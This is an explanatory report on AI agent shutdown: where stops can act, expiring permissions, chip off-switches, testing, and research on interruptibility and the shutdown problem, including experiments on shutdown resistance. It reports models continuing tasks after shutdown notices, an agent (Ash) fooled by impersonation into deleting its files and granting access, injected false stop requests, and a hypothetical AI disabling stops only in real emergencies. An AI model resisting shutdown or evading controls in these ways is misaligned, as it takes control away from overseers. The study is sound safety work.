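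Waymo's cars also halted when nobody answered, but they stopped in the road. A better default would have sent them to the kerb after a set time. At the benefits office, if nobody reviews a refusal, the claim should stay in its safe state, open and with any existing payments continuing. A new claimant would still have no income, so the office might make a provisional payment after five days without an answer and accept that some of the money will go to people who aren't entitled to it.

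## Building and testing the stop

Someone must build the control that carries out a stop before a person or an automatic rule can use it. For an AI agent, much of this work is ordinary engineering, because a model can't act by itself. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the email. Engineers can halt that program or take away its access, whatever the model writes next.

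### Where a stop can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. The table below groups some of these and adds the network, accounts and *credentials* (the passwords and digital keys that let a program into a service). The speeds are rough and assume that whoever holds the control is on duty and knows which system to stop.

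| Where the stop acts | Who holds it | Speed | What else it disables | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company hosting the model | Seconds | Other customers' work, unless the host can block one account | Actions the model has already requested |
| Program that runs the model | The deployer or its cloud company | Seconds | Other jobs in the same program | Queued jobs, and copies on other servers |
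| Tool connection | The deployer | Seconds | Other software using the connection | The agent, which may find another route |
| Credentials | The deployer or the service they open | Seconds, or hours if a key works until it expires | Anything sharing the key | Instructions the service has already accepted |
| Account | The outside service, such as a bank | Minutes to days | Staff who share the account | The agent's other accounts |
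| Network | The network operator or cloud company | Minutes | All traffic on that route, perhaps including logs | The program itself, cut off from outside |
| Chips and power | The data centre or utility | Seconds on site | Everyone's work on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and machines with backup power |

None of these halts everything. If the supplier switches off the model, the benefits office's program may still send letters that the model has already requested. If the office shuts down the program, software that restarts crashed programs may bring it back. The July 2026 intrusion also exposed a site missing from the list, a shared store of software components. OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the store but not change it, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages through it. Closing it would have cut them off from each other.

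At any of these sites, a broad stop usually does more collateral damage than a narrow one. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest working out four things before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective action is, who controls it and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The benefits office could work these out in advance. It can withdraw the program's access to the printer and the payment file without calling the supplier or affecting its other customers. Staff can then check that no more letters are coming out.

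An AI agent is easier to stop if all its requests pass through one place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents trading with each other should reach outside data only through vetted gateways. An office could route its agent's requests to the bank, the printer and the database through a single gateway, and close that gateway in an emergency. But if the gateway broke down, all of the agent's work would stop too.

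### Slow, pause, isolate or terminate

Staff can slow, pause or isolate an agent instead of terminating it. They can slow it by limiting how many actions it takes per minute, which gives them time to investigate. They can pause it before its next action and keep its place in the task. They can also isolate it, which leaves it running without access to tools or the network so they can study the fault safely. An agent is hardest to resume after termination, which ends the program and removes its permissions.

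Software can also intervene in a single action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control program that can pause an agent, refer a decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the details of an action, defer it or roll it back. If an agent tried to email 600 claimants at once, the program could let it email ten and refer the rest to a person. In tests of the core software, each decision took less than a hundred-thousandth of a second, so these checks need not slow an agent much. Tallam has not yet tested the full system on live agents, so there is little evidence of how well it would choose between these responses.

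### An agent halfway through a payment

Designers of factory machines have long had to decide how abruptly a machine should stop. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as emergency stops.

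Permission to act is to an AI agent what power is to a machine. Suppose an agent pays a claimant by sending an instruction to the bank, waiting for confirmation and then marking the claim as paid. Somebody orders a stop just after the agent sends the instruction.

- Under category 0, the office ends the program and its permissions at once. The bank makes the payment, but the claim still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay it again after a restart.
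- Under category 1, the program waits for the confirmation and marks the claim as paid. It starts nothing new and then loses its permissions.
- Under category 2, the program also finishes the payment but keeps its permissions. It can resume immediately, but a faulty agent could also start acting again.

Category 1 suits the benefits office, where a few seconds' delay does little harm, but not the agent that corrupts 50 records a second. An orderly finish that takes ten seconds would avoid one half-finished job but let the agent damage another 500 records. A compromise is to allow two seconds for an orderly finish and then cut the agent off regardless.

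The office can also make abrupt stops safer. If every payment has a unique reference number and the bank rejects repeats, the agent can't make the same payment twice after a restart.

### Choosing a safe state

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define that state. Designers can work out what is safe by asking, for each kind of unfinished task, what happens if nobody works on it for an hour, a day or a month. An undecided claim can wait an hour but not a month, so leaving it open is safe only if the fallback takes over in time.

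Chemical plants are often built so that a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process to its safe state. The benefits office could do something similar by using a simple, separate program to make existing payments. If the AI system stopped responding, that program would keep paying everyone on the last approved list.

The order of the shutdown matters too, especially if the agent has started *sub-agents*, which are further agents that each handle part of its task. If staff halt only the main agent, its sub-agents may carry on. An orderly shutdown could go like this:

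1. Stop new claims from entering the system.
2. Hold the queue of letters and payments.
3. Prevent the agent from starting more sub-agents, and halt those already running.
4. Finish or cancel the actions in progress.
5. Copy the logs to a place the agent can't reach.
6. Withdraw all permissions and end the program.

In an emergency, the office would withdraw permissions first and accept that some work will be left half-finished. It should still avoid cutting the power if it can, because that may destroy the logs that investigators need.

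Tallam's design makes sub-agents easier to halt. A sub-agent may do only what every agent and person above it in the chain may do. If the office withdraws the main agent's permission to send letters, its sub-agents lose that permission too. This works only if the software checks the whole chain before each action, not just when the sub-agent starts.

Before resuming, staff need to compare the office's records with the bank's and remove outdated jobs from the queue, such as a letter asking for a form that the claimant has since handed in. There will also be a backlog. If 600 claims arrive each day and the system can decide 800, a three-day halt leaves 1,800 claims waiting, and the system needs nine days to catch up. Restarting with a small share of claims, as in a canary release, is safer but lengthens the delay.

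### Waymo stops on freeways only

In a recent example of a partial stop, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

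The order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that rides on city streets and testing with trained specialists continued.

Waymo could make a partial stop because it can keep its cars off freeways without switching them off. The stop removed the risk where cars pass road workers at the highest speeds, and most passengers could presumably still travel. However, a partial stop is enough only if the fault is confined to the part that has stopped. City streets also have roadworks, and a car that misreads a closure on a freeway may misread one there too. The DMV also noted that cars had kept entering construction zones despite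 a previous restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May.

The benefits office could make a partial stop by holding refusals and letting approvals through. Under the faulty update, the system would still approve 462 claims a day, and clerks would decide the other 138. At 20 minutes a claim, that would take 46 hours of work a day, compared with 200 hours if the office stopped the whole system. But if the update also approves people who aren't entitled to benefits, the office would keep paying them.

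### Keeping the stop outside the agent

A separate program should stop an agent, using permissions that the agent can't change. Telling the agent to stop is simpler but can fail, because the model receives the instruction as text and interprets it along with everything else it has read. It may misunderstand the instruction or lose track of it during a long task, and some models have resisted being shut down. Perez therefore argues that an agent should not be able to judge whether a valid stop command applies to it, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

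An agent that decides for itself may also obey the wrong person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents of Chaos* with Ash, an agent that took instructions through the chat service Discord. A researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed that the account's ID number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the researcher as its owner.

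Ash then deleted the files that stored its memory and settings and gave the impostor administrative access. The researchers write in their summary that it also complied with a shutdown request, but in their screenshot caption they write only that it was preparing to shut down. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. This case study of one agent shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

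Other agents can send false stop commands too. In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that an outsider could edit. The outsider added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", and Ash observed it by emailing another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down.

Recording the owner's permanent ID number in Ash's instructions would help on Discord, but not on services without reliable IDs. A stronger solution is for the owner to sign each command with a secret digital key. The control program checks the signature before it acts, and the agent plays no part in the decision.

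These checks can also get in the way of a stop. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. For physical equipment, Perez recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. This is reasonable where a needless stop does little harm and only someone in the room can cause one. But anyone who can stop the benefits office's payments remotely should have to prove who they are.

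### Permissions that run out

All these controls depend on a person or program ordering a stop. With an expiring permission, the agent instead stops unless something renews the permission. Trains have a similar device, the dead man's switch, which applies the brakes if the driver stops responding.

The benefits office could make the system's permission to send refusals expire every Friday. To renew it, a clerk would have to complete the weekly audit of 100 claims without raising an alarm. If everyone forgot the audit, the refusals would stop instead of going out unchecked. Renewal must depend on evidence such as the audit, because an automatic timer would also renew a faulty system's permission.

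The drawback is that each false alarm in the audit would now halt the refusals, which would happen two to three times a year. The refusals would also stop whenever the clerk was ill and had no replacement.

Fast agents need shorter permissions, which leads to more false halts. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 fails because of a brief network fault:

| The permission lasts | Most records corrupted at 50 a second | Average time between false halts |
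|---|---|---|
| One minute | 3,000 | 7 days |
| One hour | 180,000 | 14 months |

The middle column assumes that the next renewal check catches the fault. The office could instead renew the permission every minute but let each renewal last five minutes. A network failure would then halt the agent only if it blocked five renewals in a row, but the agent could corrupt up to 15,000 records before its permission ran out.

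False halts also become more common when several controls must agree. In Tallam's design, an action goes ahead only if every relevant layer of control confirms it. If an action needs five layers and each works 99.9% of the time, all five work at once about 99.5% of the time, so failures would block the agent for about seven minutes a day on average.

### Off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build expiring permissions into the chips that run AI. In Hall, Nitzberg suggests that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived.

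*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, each controlling a part that the chip needs in order to compute. A circuit starts with a usage allowance of zero and sends a random number to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence for that number, which raises the allowance. Every operation lowers it, and at zero the circuit blocks its part of the chip. To use the chip without a licence, a thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of a modern AI chip.

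A chip's licence to run has to expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. But the licence also has to outlast a network failure, so Petrie suggests making it last for days. These switches would be useful against large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips, but far too slow to halt an agent mid-task. An agent corrupting 50 records a second could damage almost 13 million in three days.

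The authoriser's digital keys would also become a target. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the keys.

All this is still a proposal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) earlier suggested a version that would need only new built-in software on existing chips but would be easier to attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, but the customer may move to a company in a less regulated country, and cloud companies cannot cut off machines the customer owns.

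### How often to test

A stop can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal day. Somebody may change a password, or move the payment file to a server that the stop doesn't cover. Engineers in the process industries catch such failures with regular *proof tests*, in which they operate the shutdown system and repair whatever doesn't work.

If a stop fails silently at a steady average rate, and each test finds and repairs every failure, then approximately:

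*chance that the stop fails when needed = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2*

Suppose a stop breaks once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, it has about a 10% chance of breaking between tests, and it then stays broken for half a year on average before the next test finds the fault. The chance that it is broken at any given moment is therefore about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. With monthly tests, the chance is about 0.4%.

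A second stop helps only if it can still work when the first has failed. Two independent stops of this kind, both tested once a year, would both be broken about 0.3% of the time. If a tenth of the failures disabled both, perhaps because the stops share a login system, this would rise to about 0.8%.

The test also has to cover every part of the stop. Suppose the office presses the button every month and sees the program end, but never checks whether the payment file has stopped too. If that link accounts for a tenth of all failures, it has about a 5% chance of being broken after five years, and the monthly tests would not detect this. A proper test would halt the live system at a quiet time, measure how long it takes for the last letter and payment to go out, and look for sub-agents that are still running. Perez finds that the EU's AI Act requires companies to notify each other and the authorities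 about a dangerous system, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that it has stopped.

The failure rate is uncertain. Makers of industrial valves can estimate it from records of many similar valves, but a stop built for one office's AI system has no such history. Even if the stop passes twelve monthly tests in a row, the office can be 95% confident only that it works at least 78% of the time.

The formula also assumes that failures happen at random, regardless of when people test the stop or need it. Deliberate interference breaks that assumption. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that would shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI system that could tell a test from a real emergency might let the stop work in every monthly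 test and then disable it when somebody needed it. Weekly tests would be no better at catching this.

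## Checking that the system will let itself be stopped

Regular tests can find a broken stop mechanism, but they may miss a system that interferes with a working one. This behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. If being stopped reduces a learning system's rewards, it may learn to avoid being stopped, and a system that plans ahead may work out that it will complete more of its task if it isn't switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the second problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers have studied both problems mathematically for about ten years. More recently, they have sent shutdown requests to working models and counted how many stopped.

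Much of this work describes agents as having preferences. Here, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to that outcome, whether or not it has feelings about it.

### How interruptions can teach the wrong lesson

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person switches off the robot and carries it inside, so it gets nothing. If we ignore how long each job takes, a trip outside brings an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes carried in and only meant to keep it dry. For the same reason, a robot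 that could disable its off switch might learn to do so.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices, and not as an event in the world that the agent should learn to predict. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how much reward follows each action, and after every step they move that estimate towards a target:

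*Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes*

Suppose a robot goes outside to carry a box, and a person sometimes forces it to halt there. If the robot learns with Sarsa, it updates its estimate for going outside using the value of the halt, which is 0. Over many trips, it comes to value going outside at about half of what an uninterrupted trip is worth, so it stays in. If the robot learns with Q-learning, it uses the value of the best available action, carrying the box, even though it didn't get to do it, so it keeps going out.

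Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be repaired with a small change, so that when somebody interrupts the agent, the update uses the action the agent would have chosen itself. They left open whether every method can be repaired so easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, classes policy-gradient methods with Sarsa as unsafe unless modified. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically carry over to today's agents.

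Even for Q-learning, the proof requires the stop to fail sometimes. If the stop always worked in some situation, the agent could never find out what happens when it carries on from there. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, the button fails one time in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and one time in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller constant makes the stop more reliable but gives the agent less chance to explore. An operator who sees a robot heading for a person needs the first press to work, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

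An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also won't prepare for a planned halt. If the benefits office switches its system off at two every morning, the office won't want it to start a payment run at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives its most general result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any world whose rules involve no chance and could be written exactly as a computer program. Even this agent can be safely interruptible, in the weaker sense that its average loss shrinks to zero over time. This refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent learner must resist interruption. However, nobody can build the agent, because it would need calculations that no computer can complete.

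### The off-switch game

A system can be safely interruptible in this sense and still have a reason to disable its off switch, if it can plan and expects that being stopped would interfere with its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a system would do better to leave the switch working.

In their game, a machine is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a person. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what *U* is. It has three choices:

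- act at once, which bypasses the person and yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the machine off

Suppose the machine estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits, a person who always judges correctly allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more because the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases.

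The general formula, with E standing for the average over everything the machine considers possible, is:

*incentive to defer = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*

With a perfect judge, the machine's incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The incentive shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the machine is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so it gains only 0.1 by deferring, and at 100% it gains nothing.

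The result also depends on the machine treating the person's decision as information about *U*. If the off switch were triggered at random, the machine would learn nothing about *U* by waiting, and it would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off, whichever was better.

### Judges who are wrong or slow

Real overseers make mistakes and take time. The effect of both is easy to illustrate by extending the example, though the figures that follow are not from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

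*0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e*

Deferring is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if the person's error rate *e* is below 0.4. That threshold matches the machine's own error rate, since it would be wrong 40% of the time if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the machine would be.

If the person is always right but each hour of waiting reduces the value of deferring by 1, deferring for *t* hours is worth 6 − *t*, and it is the better choice for up to 4 hours. The losses from waiting and from the person's errors add up, so if the person is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is the better choice for up to 2 hours.

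The kind of mistake the overseer makes matters too. A person who never blocks a good action but misses 86% of the bad ones, about as many as Anthropic's testers missed, still makes deferring worth about 2.5. A person who approves everything makes it worth exactly 2, the same as acting. A machine could therefore keep deferring to an overseer who prevents no harm, losing only the time spent waiting. The game measures whether the machine has a reason to keep the switch, not whether anyone uses the switch well.

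Overconfidence does more damage. Suppose the machine estimates a 95% chance that an action is good when the true chance is 60%, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the true 60% chance, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* measures how error-prone they are. At *β* = 0 the person is always right, and at very high values they are tossing a coin. With *β* = 10, the person in the example would be wrong about 27% of the time, and deferring would be worth 3.3. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a normal curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

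*incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance that the person overrules the machine*

Responsiveness is how sharply the person's chance of approving an action rises with the action's true value. So the machine has more reason to defer if it is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow that value, and less if it is confident and the person often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

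A machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will ask more often but do less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that a machine will never defer to people who make mistakes unless it represents its uncertainty about what they value. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's values from 30 error-prone choices. Versions that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, deferred in some of the simulations, but the version that kept only its single best guess never did.

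The same paper identifies a problem with how developers collect human judgements for training language models. They usually show people two answers and require them to pick one. Someone who can't compare the two, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate, may pick differently on different days. The machine treats this inconsistency as human error, which reduces its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare the options.

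In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the person also knows exactly what the action is worth, which an overseer rarely does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers situations in which the person and the AI each know something the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often, even when both follow the best possible strategy. An office therefore can't assume that buying its overseers a better dashboard will give the system more reason to wait for them.

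All these games end after one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in a longer game, a machine with other sources of information might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and only then deciding whether to act.

### Why useful agents may care about the button

The off-switch game assumes a machine whose goal is to do what is best for people. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what happens if developers fail to build such a machine. Thornley looks for agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Three theorems in the paper show why these conditions are hard to meet together.

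1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. One that prefers a pressed button will try to cause it.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. A patient agent will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose the benefits office's system has the objective of deciding as many claims correctly as possible. A halt at noon means fewer correct decisions than a halt at five, so the system will favor the later one. If the objective counts tomorrow's claims as much as today's, the system will give up some correct decisions today to keep working tomorrow. The office wants the system to plan ahead, but planning ahead also gives it an incentive to avoid being stopped.

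Each theorem depends on conditions, and a solution has to violate at least one of them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) focuses on the condition that the agent doesn't care whether anybody has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog with something disgusting in its mouth, which it would rather eat but drops when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once asked. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the off-switch game.

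Thornley would presumably reply that developers have to train this obedience into the agent, and that it is hard to train reliably. Thorstad's argument also covers less than an ordinary operator needs. He argues that the theorems don't show that agents about to cause an existential catastrophe would resist being stopped, because resisting would take an extreme disregard for what people want. The benefits office also needs its system to stop when the harm is much smaller.

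Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar. They assume that training fixes an agent's goals only in situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with that training is equally likely. In a new situation with many ways to carry on and one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that models learn general lessons from their training. A model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake probably won't steal another. This seems right about today's language models, but it doesn't show which lesson about shutdown they have learned.

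### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The benefits office's system would prefer making 300 correct decisions before a noon shutdown to making 200, but it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at five. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything to delay the shutdown.

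Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with small agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training reward shrinks if the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which pushes it to vary them. The researchers scored the agents on two measures:

*neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)*

*usefulness = average of (coins collected ÷ most coins possible in a run of that length)*

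With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each length half the time. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness hides a loss. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and an agent that presses it can collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, so if the short game yields one coin, it averages 1.5 coins where an ordinary agent gets 2. It would still press the button only half the time if the longer game yielded 100 coins.

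This would be a problem at the benefits office if the system had to renew its own expiring permission, because a neutral agent might not renew it. That is another reason to leave the renewal to a clerk. The coin experiments also provide little evidence about language models, which developers train differently and on far more varied tasks.

### Ranking the stop above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over every other goal. They start with a simpler idea, which is to add a bonus for obeying:

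*total value = value of the task + bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction*

Suppose each correctly decided claim is worth 1 and the bonus for shutting down is 1,000. The system gains more by shutting down if it has one day of 600 claims ahead, but more by carrying on if it has two days, or 1,200 claims. Enough work will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because infinity plus 600 is the same as infinity plus 10, so the system's total reward would be the same whether it did good work or bad.

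A *lexicographic* ranking avoids this. The system first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. No amount of work can then justify ignoring a stop, but the system still prefers 600 correct decisions to 10 when nobody has asked it to stop.

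Absolute priorities usually cause problems. A car that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown instruction is clearer and its consequences easier to plan for, provided the people and systems around the AI can handle the shutdown. When an autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over. At the benefits office, clerks and a separate payment program would have to do the same.

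The main difficulty is building such a system, and Benavoli and colleagues leave that to future work. Developers shape today's models largely through examples and feedback, which makes a strict ranking hard to teach. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time, the system learns whichever preference is more common in the data. A system with a strict ranking might also spend all its time checking that the button works, and never decide a claim, if it could always make its obedience slightly more certain.

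*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks an agent's goals, one of which is to preserve people's ability to switch it off. It proves that in a one-step game, the best strategy for such an agent is to defer. It also shows that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can let people correct it and still do them more harm than good.

### An AI whose goal is to be switched off

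In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI whose main goal is to be switched off, and which does its job only if it can't achieve that. While the AI is weak, it can't reach the off switch, so it works. If it becomes dangerously capable, it can reach the switch and shuts itself down.

Conitzer imagines putting an AI inside two nested *sandboxes*, which are closed environments that limit what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the off switch just outside it. For each ability that worries them, developers would build an easy way for an AI with that ability to leave the inner sandbox and reach the switch. For example, if they fear that the AI will gain open access to the internet, they could set up a website that switches the AI off the first time it visits, and tell the AI about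 the site.

Conitzer lists what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is already enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test an AI at that weaker level before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI does press the switch at once.
- People then stop building stronger AI.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, which would defeat the purpose. Developers would also have to anticipate every dangerous ability. Even an AI that rarely reached the switch could cause problems. If the benefits office relied on one for five years and it then escaped the inner sandbox and switched itself off, payments would depend on whatever fallback the office had kept.

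Training could also produce the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that an AI rewarded for steps towards shutdown may come to value the steps themselves, and so keep running in order to continue taking them. Conitzer presents the approach as an addition to other safeguards and warns against relying on it to push ahead with more powerful systems.

### What models do when someone asks them to stop

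None of these proposals describes how developers have built the agents now in use, so researchers have tested how those agents respond to shutdown. In the best-known experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

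Instructions made a large difference. When the user's message told models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the *system prompt* than in the user's message, even though models should normally put the system prompt's standing instructions above the user's.

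Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the models may simply have been confused. According to Thorstad, they found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained that they should shut themselves down by continuing to the next task. Resistance also disappeared when the instructions explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

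Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one harmless task and that most of the thirteen models caused few problems. These are good reasons not to treat it as evidence that AI systems would resist a stop during a catastrophe. They are less reassuring for an operator, because someone halting a faulty agent in a hurry may well write an unclear message, and an agent that carries on because it misunderstood does the same damage as one that carries on for any other reason.

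### A stop request that the agent can check

An agent may also have good reason to doubt a stop request, because outsiders can plant false ones in the files it reads. A model that ignores these false requests is behaving correctly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this caution from resistance by letting models check a digital signature before deciding whether to stop.

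The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and asked the model under test to respond. The recordings came from three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and real conversations between developers and an agent (SWE-chat). The researchers tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 50 recordings per collection, for a total of 63,000 tests. They counted a model as non-compliant if it refused, postponed the shutdown or kept working.

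Most models nearly always stopped. Across all seven, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on the software repairs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the real conversations. The researchers also ran the first two collections without signatures. In a further test, again without signatures, they hid 32 false stop requests per model in files and query results. The results for the command-line tasks show how differently the models behaved:

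| Model | Ignored a real request, signature available | Ignored a real request, no signature | Obeyed a false request, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

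Without signatures, the models that obeyed real stop requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with false ones. Gemini ignored only 4% of real requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones, so anyone who could insert a sentence into a claimant's file could probably stop it. Fable 5 obeyed only one false request but ignored almost a quarter of the real ones. When Fable 5 could check signatures, it obeyed every real request in this collection. The rates for false requests are uncertain because there were so few of them. Even Qwen, which obeyed none, could have a true rate of up to about 9%.

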